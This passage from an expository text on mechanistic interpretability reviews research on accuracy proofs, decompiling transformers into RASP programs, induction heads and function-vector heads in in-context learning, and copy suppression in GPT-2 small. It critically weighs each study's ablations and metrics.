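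ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, and the trained weights set its width and height. Since the curve's steepness has a known limit, the spacing of the phases limits the difference between the rectangles' total area and the true area. This gives an error bound without running the network on any pair. Yip and colleagues count a bound as meaningful when the relative error is below 100%, which is a weak standard. The bound applies to the MLP's output, not to the accuracy of the whole model.

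Proofs can also help compare rival accounts. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. The 120 possible reorderings give 14,400 pairs. One earlier group of researchers had proposed that such networks multiply matrices representing the reorderings, while another had proposed that each neuron treats certain sets of reorderings (cosets) alike.

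Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proposed an account that includes observations from both. In their account, the neurons' weights come from small sets of vectors, and any reordering only permutes the vectors within each set. An idealised network built this way has the same margin between the right answer and the best wrong answer on every pair, so a single run is enough to check it. The proof limits how far the trained network's logits can differ from the idealised ones, and a pair counts as correct if the margin is larger than that limit.

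The proof guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest, averaging 50.4%. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. When Wu, Jaburi and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that many of these networks departed from the account, for example by lacking some of the neurons it requires. The average guarantee was 91.7% without those networks. Because this figure leaves out networks that don't fit the account, it isn't an independent test of the account.

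A proof based on the coset account guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network. This is only weak evidence against the account, because some of the choices made in turning the informal explanation into a proof may have been too pessimistic. A high guarantee from a short proof would have been strong evidence for it. Successful interventions are weak evidence for an account, although failed ones are strong evidence against it. Earlier researchers had used interventions to support the coset account, but Wu, Jaburi and colleagues got results in the same direction from a network that they knew the account couldn't describe.

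So far, researchers have had to write a new proof by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, a separate network that learns a single set of features from which it reconstructs a model's activations at many layers. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible reconstruction error at layer $l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

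Here $K_l$ is the largest factor by which layer $l$ can multiply an existing error, and $\delta_l$ is the error it adds. If every layer could double an error, an error added by the first of eight layers could be 128 times as large after the last.

Part of $\delta_l$ arises because the proof treats features separately, while an MLP neuron responds to their sum. In a small language model trained on children's stories, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the total feature input to an average neuron. A training penalty raised this share to 80% but increased the reconstruction loss by 20%. The method gives useful bounds within a single MLP layer, but its bounds for the full model are still vacuous. These techniques therefore cannot provide a proof about sorting in a large model.

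### Rewriting a transformer as a program

A program can cover every list length without a worst-case guarantee. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate trained transformers into a version of it with four main operations:

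- `select` scores pairs of positions, like the QK circuit.
- `aggregate` turns the scores into attention weights and takes the weighted average.
- `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position, like an MLP layer.
- `project` turns a result into logits.

The first translation is exact if layer normalisation is linear, but it has a separate variable for every path through the network, so its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. For the task of finding the most frequent character, a one-layer model became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer model became one of about 16.2 million lines, which is far too long to read.

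Huang and colleagues then put an adjustable gate on each connection and train the gates to keep the output close to the original with as few connections as possible. A closed gate replaces its input with a learned constant. For large models, they prune in stages to avoid writing out the full program. Where possible, they replace the remaining tables and functions with simple patterns from a library, such as "the key equals the query". Both programs for the most frequent character shrank to the same three lines.

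Huang and colleagues call a program faithful if it matches the model on at least 90% of inputs. For sorting, a match means the same prediction at every step of the sorted half, so the threshold applies to whole lists. A faithful program can still differ from the model on up to one list in ten, and those could be the lists that distinguish one algorithm from another.

For their ablations, Huang and colleagues learn the constants that best preserve the output, whereas the proofs by Gross and colleagues give the unexplained parts their worst possible values. A successful extraction therefore shows that a short program can reproduce most of the behaviour when the removed parts take favourable values.

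### An extracted sorting program

The sorting program comes from a model with one layer, one head and an MLP layer. Its input begins with BOS and ends with SEP, and it must finish the sorted list with EOS, an end marker. For the list [10, 15, 4, 9], the correct output is 4, 9, 10, 15, EOS. The program works as follows:

1. `select` scores each earlier token against the current one. The highest scores go to numbers slightly larger than the current number, and the scores fall as the numbers get larger. For SEP, the smallest numbers score highest.
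2. `aggregate` turns these scores into weights over the tokens. If the current number is 9, most of the weight goes to 10.
3. `element_wise_op` keeps only the token with the largest weight. If no token clearly leads, it chooses EOS instead.
4. `project` passes the chosen token to the logits.
5. A softmax turns the logits into a prediction.

At 15, no larger number is left in the list. The remaining scores are nearly equal, so the weights spread out, and the third line produces EOS.

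The first two lines of the program are the successor query, and the third resolves the ambiguity caused by diffuse attention. In McDougall's model, which has no MLP layer, the entries beside the OV diagonal have a similar effect for close numbers. The third line is the least certain, because no pattern in the library matched it and Huang and colleagues inferred what it does from sample inputs and outputs.

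The method also recovered the two-step induction mechanism from a model that copies lists of distinct tokens. In that program, two `select` operations play the roles of the previous-token head and the induction head. Every operation matched a library pattern, so this program needed less human interpretation than the sorting program.

Huang and colleagues trained ten sorting models with different seeds, and all ten yielded programs. There were only two distinct programs, and the tables in models with the same pruned structure had an average correlation of 0.96. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the seed, but all ten models had the same architecture and training settings. Gatmiry and colleagues found that changing the vocabulary or the embedding width can change which algorithm a model learns.

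The representative sorting model was also accurate on long lists, unlike the one-head, single-stage models of Gatmiry and colleagues. It sorted 97.8% of lists with up to 50 numbers and 100% of those with 51 to 150. The training lists may explain the difference. All numbers came from a vocabulary of 150, so about a third of the gaps in the longest training lists were 1. The longer test lists contain even more small gaps and few large ones. The perfect score on them is therefore little evidence that the model handles large gaps, and large gaps may have caused its mistakes on the shorter lists.

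### Where extraction fails

On eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, at least one model stayed accurate on longer inputs, and Huang and colleagues extracted a program for each of these tasks. They could not extract one for copying strings with repeated symbols, deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s, or binary addition, where no model generalised well to longer inputs. They conclude that models which generalise often run short programs, and that the others probably use more tangled methods.

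The results with different seeds fit this conclusion less well. On one copying task, all ten models generalised but only seven yielded programs. On another task, no model met the 90% threshold for long inputs, but two still yielded programs. The method also failed on five of the 14 models that generalised on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by simple rules.

One cause of failure is that the translation replaces layer normalisation's input-dependent scaling factor with a fixed value. A model may use the varying scale in its computation, for instance to restore the size of an average that shrinks on longer lists, and the translation then no longer matches the model.

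Huang and colleagues trained four models to recognise correctly nested brackets, with maximum depths of 2, 3, 4 and 12. All four generalised perfectly or nearly so. The extraction method worked at depths 2, 4 and 12 but failed at depth 3, because the linear replacement changed too many predictions. The task is unlikely to be the cause, since it has a short program at depths 2 and 4. A failed extraction therefore does not show that a model lacks a simple algorithm.

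Normalisation doesn't fully explain the failures, however. When Huang and colleagues kept the original normalisation, most of the models that had failed still needed a large share of their connections. They also tested six models that were nearly perfect on the training lengths but poor on longer inputs, and required a match only on the training lengths. Three of the six could then be pruned to a faithful linearised circuit.

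Huang and colleagues haven't applied the method to large language models. It currently requires GPT-2-style models with learned position embeddings, which most modern language models don't use. They think a whole language model is unlikely to have a short program but might contain short subprograms, as induction heads suggest.

### Models whose algorithm is known

For an ordinary trained model, nobody has the correct program to compare with the extracted one. Compiling a transformer from a known program solves this problem. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, translates RASP code into transformer weights. It gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream and builds attention heads and MLP layers to carry out the operations. Researchers can then check whether a method recovers the original program. Huang and colleagues list several projects that have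 attempted this.

Compiled models are useful for finding mistakes in a method, but they are unusually tidy because no training process has spread a variable over several heads, added backups or left behind irrelevant components. The algorithm may also differ from the one a trained model would learn. A standard RASP program for sorting counts how many numbers are smaller than each one and moves it to the matching position. Recovering this program doesn't show that a method would also recognise a successor query. The choice of ablation matters even in compiled models, as Miller and colleagues showed when they tested circuit discovery on them.

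InterpBench, a collection of models that Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, uses training to make the weights more realistic. The models learn to solve a task while an extra training objective pushes chosen components to behave like the variables of a known program under interchange interventions. The objective also discourages the other components from affecting the output. Researchers call these models semi-synthetic because gradient descent produces the weights but a person chooses the circuit.

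The extra objective is also the main limitation, because it rewards a model for responding to interventions as the program predicts, which is what many interpretability methods test for. Ordinary training rewards only correct outputs, so it does not push a model to keep each variable in one place or to stop components outside a circuit from affecting the output. A method that fails on a compiled or semi-synthetic model is unlikely to be reliable on an ordinary one. Success shows that a method can find a circuit made easy to separate, but the method may still miss one that is spread out or duplicated.

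## Finding induction heads in larger models and measuring what they do

Program extraction and accuracy proofs don't yet work on large language models, so research on copying in these models has mostly started with individual heads. Researchers look for heads that behave like the induction heads of a two-layer model, ablate them and measure which abilities the model loses. They have reached opposite conclusions about how much these heads matter, mainly because they measured different abilities and removed different heads.

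### Defining a head by its behaviour

In a two-layer model without MLP layers, an investigator can recognise an induction head from its weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, wanted to study models with up to 40 layers and 13 billion weights, where MLP layers and the many paths between heads make this much harder. They therefore defined an induction head by what it does on a sequence of random tokens that repeats. Such a head has two properties:

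- Prefix matching: the head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token.
- Copying: the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

As in the earlier test on the two-layer model, random tokens keep ordinary word associations, such as "Harry" with "Potter", from guiding the head.

The definition doesn't specify a mechanism, and Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a different one from that in the two-layer model. In this mechanism, an earlier head attends from the current token to its previous copy and passes on that copy's position. The induction head then attends to the next position. The earlier head's output enters the induction head's queries, whereas in the two-layer model it enters the keys. Both kinds of induction head would pass the test, so a high score identifies the behaviour but not the mechanism.

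### Two scores on a repeated sequence

Here is a random sequence of three tokens, shown twice:

[tax, moon, grip, tax, moon, grip]

At the second "tax", an induction head should attend to the first "moon". At the second "moon" it should attend to the first "grip", and at the second "grip" to the second "tax". If the head puts 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention on these tokens, its prefix-matching score is the average, 0.8. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use a score of this kind. For a sequence $r_1, \dots, r_n$ followed by its copy $r'_1, \dots, r'_n$, it is

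$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(r'_i \to r_{i+1})$$

where $a(x \to y)$ is the attention weight from $x$ to $y$, and $r_{n+1}$ stands for $r'_1$. They set $n$ to 50 and average over 1,000 random sequences.

Olsson and colleagues instead used a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times. Each token in the fourth copy has appeared three times before, so a perfect induction head could split its attention among three correct targets. The score should add up the attention weights on the correct targets at each position, then average these sums over positions. Averaging all the individual weights would cap the score at 0.5, even for a perfect head.

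To calculate the copying score, Olsson and colleagues convert the head's output into logits, subtract their average, and find the share of the total rise that goes to the token the head attended to. If a head attends to "moon" and raises that token's logit by 6 and those of the other tokens in the sequence by 2 in total, the share is three-quarters. They then rescale the share to run from −1, if only other tokens rise, to 1, if only the attended token does.

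Many researchers now use the prefix-matching score alone. Crosbie and Shutova (2024) do this in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, though they add that identifying a true induction head requires a mechanistic check. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports similar distributions of scores on random sequences and on well-formed prompts with examples, so the random-token test doesn't seem to select heads that match prefixes only in meaningless text. However, in models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with good prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores. These aren't induction heads, but an investigator who used only the prefix-matching score would ablate them along with the real ones.

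The cut-off also affects which heads count as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2% of heads in each model, while Crosbie and Shutova take the top 1% and the top 3%. A percentage cut-off always selects some heads, even in a model that has no induction heads. A fixed threshold avoids this, but the number of heads above it can change with the length of the test sequence.

### Comparing the scores with the weights

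Where the weights are readable, they offer an independent check. For copying, Olsson and colleagues used the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the OV circuit and computed

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

which is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. Many heads that aren't induction heads also copy, so prefix matching needs a test of its own. If $p$ labels an earlier head that attends to the previous token, the relevant part of the induction head's QK circuit is

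$$W_E W_Q \,\left(W_E W_V^{p} W_O^{p} W_K\right)^\top$$

Each row of this table corresponds to a current token, and each column to the token just before the attended one. An induction head should give high scores where these two tokens are the same, which is along the diagonal. The sum of the diagonal equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so a large positive sum indicates matching. When there are several earlier heads, Olsson and colleagues add up their tables, giving more weight to heads that attend more consistently to the previous token.

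In small attention-only models, both measures correlated well with the behavioural scores. This supports using the scores instead of analysing the weights in those models, but Olsson and colleagues had no comparable way to read the weights of models with MLP layers. The diagonal test would also miss the position-based heads in GPT-2, because it covers only information that enters through the keys.

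Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes a more demanding check in a comment published with the paper. In two-layer attention-only models, he and his colleagues replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the head's contribution to the loss remained. For the previous-token head, a pattern that attends exactly one step back recovered 99%. For the induction head, a pattern that attends to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches of two consecutive tokens recovered another 10%. A head can therefore score highly as an induction head even when the simple rule describes only part of its attention, as the causal scrubbing results also showed.

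### Six lines of evidence

Olsson and colleagues used their definition to argue for the broader hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. They analysed 34 models, including small ones with one to six layers and a "full-scale" series with 13 million to 13 billion weights.

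| Line of evidence | Models covered | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together in training | One to six layers, and 13 million to 13 billion weights | Correlational |
| A change of architecture shifts both | One and two layers | Causal, but indirect |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | One to six layers, with and without MLP layers | Causal |
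| Some induction heads also do more abstract matching | Examples from the 13-billion-weight model | Examples only |
| The weights explain how the heads work | Small attention-only models | Reasoning from the mechanism |
| Small and large models give similar measurements | 13 million to 13 billion weights, compared with small models | Analogy |

In models with more than one layer, the loss difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 during a short period of training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 means the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Prefix-matching scores jumped in the same period. One-layer models, which can't form ordinary induction heads, showed neither change. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the two jumps could have a common cause. During this period a model may be learning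 to combine heads from different layers, which would make both induction heads and other mechanisms possible. They also had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each full-scale model, so the timing of the jumps is less precise for those models.

To test the link more directly, they changed how the keys are computed. In their "smeared key" models, each head can mix the key at position $j$ with the key before it:

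$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. In "blue fox ran blue", the key at "fox" can now contain information about "blue" without a previous-token head, so one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. The experiment supports the claim that shifted keys are what small models lack, but it doesn't exclude additional mechanisms in larger models.

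Ablation gave the strongest evidence. Olsson and colleagues zeroed the output of one head at a time while keeping all attention patterns from the normal run. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLP layers, they found clear evidence that induction heads contribute, but weaker evidence that they account for most of it, because an MLP layer can combine the outputs of several heads. They ran no ablations on the full-scale models. Because the attention patterns stayed fixed, removing a previous-token head couldn't change where the induction heads attended, so these ablations don't measure how much induction heads depend on previous-token heads.

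*Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that ablating a head in a finished model shows only that the model needs the head at that point in training, not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. The smeared-key experiment helps address that question because it changes what can form during training.

The remaining arguments are weaker for large models. In the 13-billion-weight model, Olsson and colleagues found heads that passed the random-token test and also helped with translation or matched abstract patterns, but a few examples can't show how much such heads contribute overall. The analogy between small and large models is based on their similar training curves. Larger models have many more heads, and Olsson and colleagues say that other combinations of heads may form at the same time as induction heads and together matter more. They rate their evidence for the broad hypothesis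 as strong and causal only for small attention-only models, and as correlational for large models.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

Removing most of the heads that weren't induction heads increased the loss difference, which makes it an odd measure of learning from context. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a damaged model predicts fewer tokens by ordinary means, which leaves more for in-context learning to predict. An increase can therefore mean that the model got worse at early tokens.

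The measure is also about the same, roughly 0.4, for a two-layer model and for one with 13 billion weights. Large models have a lower loss at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. Larger models are generally better at learning a task from a few examples, so a measure that barely changes with size is unlikely to track that ability well.

Yin and Steinhardt therefore distinguish this quantity, which they call the token-loss difference, from few-shot accuracy. A few-shot prompt contains several solved examples, such as "hot → cold, tall → short", followed by a new question, and accuracy is the share of new questions the model answers correctly. A second group of attention heads seems to matter for few-shot accuracy.

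### Function-vector heads

Todd and colleagues reported in 2024 that some heads carry a representation of the task shown by the examples. Adding their combined output, the function vector, to a run without useful examples can make the model perform the task anyway. To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt followed Todd and colleagues' method:

1. Run the model on prompts with correct examples of a task and average each head's output.
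2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might now go with "short".
3. Insert a head's average output into a run on the shuffled prompt and measure how much the model's preference for the correct answer increases.

A head's function-vector score is this increase, averaged over prompts and tasks. Attention on a repeated random sequence doesn't enter into it.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models: seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, four GPT-2 models from 117 million to 1.6 billion, and Llama 2 with 7 billion. In seven of the models, none of the top 2% of induction heads were among the top 2% of function-vector heads. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. The two scores were still related. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction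 heads ranked similarly for function vectors.

This relationship complicates ablation. The top 10% of induction heads probably include some strong function-vector heads, so any loss of accuracy from removing the whole set could come from those. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran each ablation in two versions. The first removed the highest-scoring heads of one kind. The second skipped any head that was also in the top 2% for the other kind and removed the next one on the list instead.

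The researchers removed between 1% and 20% of the heads by replacing each one's output with its average over the task data. They calculated function-vector scores on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples in each prompt.

| What they removed | Effect on few-shot accuracy | Effect on token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing the top function-vector heads | About the same as random heads in models above 1 billion weights | Larger than for function-vector heads in models above 345 million weights, though less so as models grow |
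| Function-vector heads, sparing the top induction heads | A large drop, which grows relative to the drop for induction heads as models get larger | Smaller than for induction heads in models above 345 million weights |

In the ordinary version, removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, so the overlap accounts for much of their apparent importance. In the smallest model, with 70 million weights, the two kinds of head had similar effects. Replacing a head's output with zeros or with another head's output didn't change the overall result.

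The comparison probably favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them by their causal effect on few-shot tasks but chose induction heads by where they attend in random text. Although the evaluation tasks were separate, heads that help with one set of few-shot tasks are likely to help with another. Comparing induction heads with random heads is fairer, and in the larger models the induction heads did no better. This result concerns induction heads that aren't also strong function-vector heads. Ablating a head that is both can't show how much each behaviour contributes.

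### Tasks that a copying head could solve

Crosbie and Shutova came to the opposite conclusion from experiments on Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In their simplest tasks, the model had to label a sequence "Foo" if it repeated a pair of letters, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if the letters were random. Other tasks used pairs of words, such as a fruit followed by an animal. Crosbie and Shutova removed the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores by replacing their outputs with averages over ordinary text. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

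They also ran a more specific test, keeping the heads but blocking their attention to any token that had followed a token similar to the current one. If the heads help by induction, blocking this attention should hurt performance about as much as removing the heads. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3-8B with ten examples in the prompt, where guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Full model | Top 3% of induction heads removed | Induction attention blocked in those heads | 3% random heads removed |
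|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters (X H X H) | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5% | 52.9% | 58.9% | 84.6% |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | 80.4% | 50.7% | 52.3% | 71.5% |
| Word pairs, first set | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| Word pairs, second set | 99.4% | 67.2% | 81.1% | 97.7% |

On the letter tasks, blocking the attention did more than 80% as much damage as removing the heads, so these heads seem to contribute mostly induction. On the word pairs, it did only about 57% as much, so the heads probably contribute something else as well. Removing 1% of heads, about ten of the model's 1,024, reduced accuracy on repeated letters to 59.7% but left it above 94% on both sets of word pairs. Crosbie and Shutova report that on standard language tasks, removing induction heads brought accuracy with examples close to accuracy without examples.

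The disagreement with Yin and Steinhardt may well come from the tasks. In Crosbie and Shutova's labelling tasks, the correct answer is always a word that appears in the prompt, so a head could find a similar earlier example and copy its label. Yin and Steinhardt mostly asked for outputs that weren't in the prompt, which a head can't produce by copying alone. Model size can't explain the disagreement, because both of Crosbie and Shutova's models are larger than any of Yin and Steinhardt's.

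The choice of heads may also matter. Crosbie and Shutova didn't spare function-vector heads, and such heads could cause the kind of damage left over on the word pairs after blocking induction. Repeating their experiment with the strongest function-vector heads left in place would show how much of the drop comes from the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads, and how much from the task.

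### Training models to copy more

If induction heads drive few-shot learning, training that encourages them might improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this with models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights. They trained each size in four ways:

- on natural text only
- with added snippets in which 20 random tokens repeat in the same order
- with added snippets in which the tokens repeat in reverse order
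- with a mixture of both kinds of snippet

At the start of training, half of the natural texts came with a snippet, and this share fell steadily to zero. All four versions of a model trained for the same number of steps, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

In the two smaller sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear two or three layers earlier and in slightly greater numbers, but few-shot performance hardly changed. At 1 billion weights, the model trained only on natural text had earlier and stronger induction heads and was clearly the best on 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list. The evidence that more induction activity doesn't improve few-shot learning therefore comes from the smaller models. Reverse copying barely developed in any model, even after training on reversed snippets.

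Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. Each layer has 12 to 24 heads, so 2% is less than one head, and they apparently removed one per layer. The table gives the relative change in the average score on the 19 tasks and, in brackets, the change after removing random heads instead.

| Training text | 0.13 billion weights | 0.5 billion weights | 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
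| Natural text only | −22.6% (+17.0%) | −14.6% (−4.2%) | −19.5% (−4.0%) |
| With forward copying | −4.9% (+7.3%) | −10.3% (+3.8%) | −14.5% (−2.6%) |
| With reverse copying | −5.3% (+5.3%) | −8.3% (−1.2%) | −12.9% (+0.7%) |
| With the mixture | −19.2% (0.0%) | −12.5% (0.0%) | −8.7% (−4.0%) |

Removing induction heads did more harm than removing random heads in every case, and it harmed the natural-text models most. Sabry and Belz conclude that these models depend on a few induction heads, whereas training on the snippets produces ones that can replace each other.

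At 1 billion weights, the head counts complicate the redundancy explanation. Twelve of the selected heads had a positive induction score in the natural-text model, compared with six in the model trained on forward copying. The ablation therefore removed more working induction heads from the natural-text model, which could explain its larger drop. At the smaller sizes, the natural-text models had slightly fewer such heads than the models trained on the mixture but still lost more, as the redundancy explanation predicts. But these differences in loss are only two or three percentage points, and removing random heads from one of the smallest models raised its score by 17%, so the measurements are noisy.

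These results also seem to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads matter no more than random ones in larger models. But Sabry and Belz used models of at most 1 billion weights and didn't spare function-vector heads. They also trained their models for a much shorter time, the largest on about 20 billion tokens. In the Pythia models, function-vector heads appeared only after about 33 billion tokens, roughly 11% of the way through training. Function-vector heads may therefore hardly have formed in Sabry and Belz's models, which would make those models rely more on induction.

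### Heads that change during training

A head's score depends on when in training the investigator measures it. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through eight checkpoints. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became strong function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier, which then declined. No head changed in the opposite direction. An investigator who scored a model early in training would have classified these heads as induction heads and might have attributed their later effect on few-shot accuracy to copying.

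Yin and Steinhardt suggest two explanations. Some heads may start out doing induction and stop once the more effective mechanism develops. Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores fall because their attention has become more varied. Yin and Steinhardt think the second explanation fits less well, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does considerable damage.

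The number of induction heads seems to settle early. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examined three models of about 1 billion weights and found that the induction circuit grew to three to six heads within the first 6 to 25 billion tokens, then stayed the same size or shrank slightly for the rest of training, which ran to between 300 billion and 5 trillion tokens. In the Pythia models, few-shot accuracy kept improving long after induction heads had appeared, so something other than the number of induction heads must explain the later improvement.

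Some training methods produce several induction heads from one. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) studied models that start with few layers and grow by duplicating them. In its models with 3 billion weights, most of the strongest final induction heads were duplicates of early induction heads, trained further. A grown model may therefore have more high-scoring heads than an ordinary one without having learned more ways to copy.

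Why induction heads appear so suddenly also matters for the argument from timing. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training samples most influenced induction heads and found them spread evenly over training. The heads continued to develop when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in the period around the jump. This makes it unlikely that a sudden change in the data caused both induction heads and in-context learning.

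Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, give a mathematical account of the first half of the mechanism. They studied a one-layer model that learns to output the previous token, and described its attention as a mixture of equal attention to every position and attention to the previous position. With ordinary softmax attention, the best mixture jumps towards the previous position at about 300 training examples, whereas with linear attention, which has no softmax, it shifts gradually.

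If previous-token heads also form abruptly in language models, every mechanism that depends on them could improve at the same time. We would then expect induction scores and in-context learning to jump together, even if heads other than induction heads produced much of the in-context learning. The theory covers only a simplified copying task, so it makes this common cause plausible but doesn't establish it.

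### Better copying with fewer induction heads

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, give a clear example of why the number of induction heads is poor evidence of how well a model copies. They added a component to the end of a language model that can point to an earlier position and output the token found there. If $h_t$ is the final vector at position $t$, this component gives an earlier position $\tau$ the weight

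$$\alpha_t(\tau) = \mathrm{softmax}_\tau\!\left(\frac{(W_K h_\tau)^\top W_Q h_t}{\sqrt{D}}\right)$$

where $D$ is the width of the model. The probability of copying a token $v$ is the sum of the weights on all positions that contain $v$. The model then combines this with its ordinary prediction:

$$p(v) = (1 - \lambda_t)\,p_{\mathrm{LM}}(v) + \lambda_t\,p_{\mathrm{CP}}(v)$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the ordinary prediction and $p_{\mathrm{CP}}$ is the copying prediction. The model learns the share $\lambda_t$ from ordinary next-token training, without instructions about when to copy.

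Godey and Artzi compared models of 1.7 billion weights with and without this component on random sequences that repeat once. They counted a head as an induction head if its average attention to the correct token exceeded 0.3. On sequences totaling 128 tokens, the copy-paste models had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models.

The copy-paste models also copied better. The versions with full attention in at least some layers predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length tested, while the ordinary full-attention model got worse as the distance between the copies grew. At a total length of 2,048 tokens, the ordinary model's average loss was 13.8, compared with 10.8 for guessing uniformly among all tokens. It typically gave the correct token about a twentieth of the probability that a uniform guess would, even though the earlier copy was well within its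 training context.

The model still uses attention to copy. The added component matches queries with keys and attends to an earlier position, much as an induction head does, but it sits outside the layers in which Godey and Artzi counted heads. They conclude that it does work that ordinary models spread across many heads. The result therefore doesn't show that an ordinary transformer could copy this well with only four induction heads.

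A count of induction heads can mislead in both directions. An investigator who found only four might have wrongly predicted poor copying, and one who found 13 to 15 might have wrongly predicted good copying at any distance. Comparing counts between two models is informative only if copying could happen in the same places in both. Even then, the count comes from attention patterns, so the investigator still has to measure copying directly and ablate the heads together to find out whether the model relies on them.

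## Comparing copy suppression in a sorting model and in GPT-2

Urdshals and Urdshals named one arrangement in their sorting model "copy suppression" after a head in GPT-2 small, because both models contain a head that lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to. If the two heads share a mechanism, researchers could study copy suppression in a model with 52 tokens and apply what they learn to language models. Neither the shared name nor a similar-looking OV table establishes that the heads work the same way.

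### Three steps in GPT-2 small

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7, which is head 7 of layer 10 when both are counted from zero. It is one of the two negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit. They describe its main role in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
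2. The head attends from the current position back to "love".
3. The head lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

On the indirect-object task, the name movers correctly predict "Mary", but the head suppresses that prediction. A head that seems to hurt the model's performance on one narrow task can therefore be useful on ordinary text.

McDougall and colleagues checked this on web text similar to GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head had the greatest effect, which accounted for half of its total benefit. In 80% of the sample, the same token was among the ten most likely next tokens before the head acted, the two tokens the head attended to most, and the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. To read the model's prediction before the head acted, they used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the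 residual stream partway through the model.

The head's weights support the same account. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token's own logit among the ten that the head lowers most. To test the QK circuit, McDougall and colleagues built queries from unembedding vectors, which represent tokens the model is about to predict, and keys from the first MLP layer's output for each token. For 95.7% of tokens, the query scored highest with the same token's key. The match was much weaker when the queries also came from the first MLP layer, which suggests that the head does not simply match similar tokens. That was a possibility because GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding.

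These tables use idealised inputs. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the keys on real text with idealised versions, the head's attention to the relevant tokens fell by a median of 0.09, compared with an average attention of 0.21. The tables therefore miss a good part of what the head responds to.

### Keeping only the claimed mechanism

An ordinary ablation removes the whole head. McDougall and colleagues instead removed everything except copy suppression:

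- They kept the head's output from an earlier token only if that token was among the 5% of tokens in the text that the model most favoured as the next one. They replaced the output from the others with an average.
- From what remained, they kept only the part that lowers the attended token's own logit.

They then measured the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the normal and the altered predictions. If $\overline{D}_{\text{kept}}$ is the average divergence under this ablation and $\overline{D}_{\text{mean}}$ is the average when the head's whole direct effect is replaced by its mean, the share explained is

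$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{mean}}}$$

The result was 76.9%, but this figure depends heavily on the metric. The share was 82% when measured by the average change in loss, where helpful and harmful changes can cancel, and 45% when measured by the absolute change in loss. Head 10.7 scored highest, but many other late heads also scored above 50% under the QK and OV parts of this ablation, so zero isn't the right baseline.

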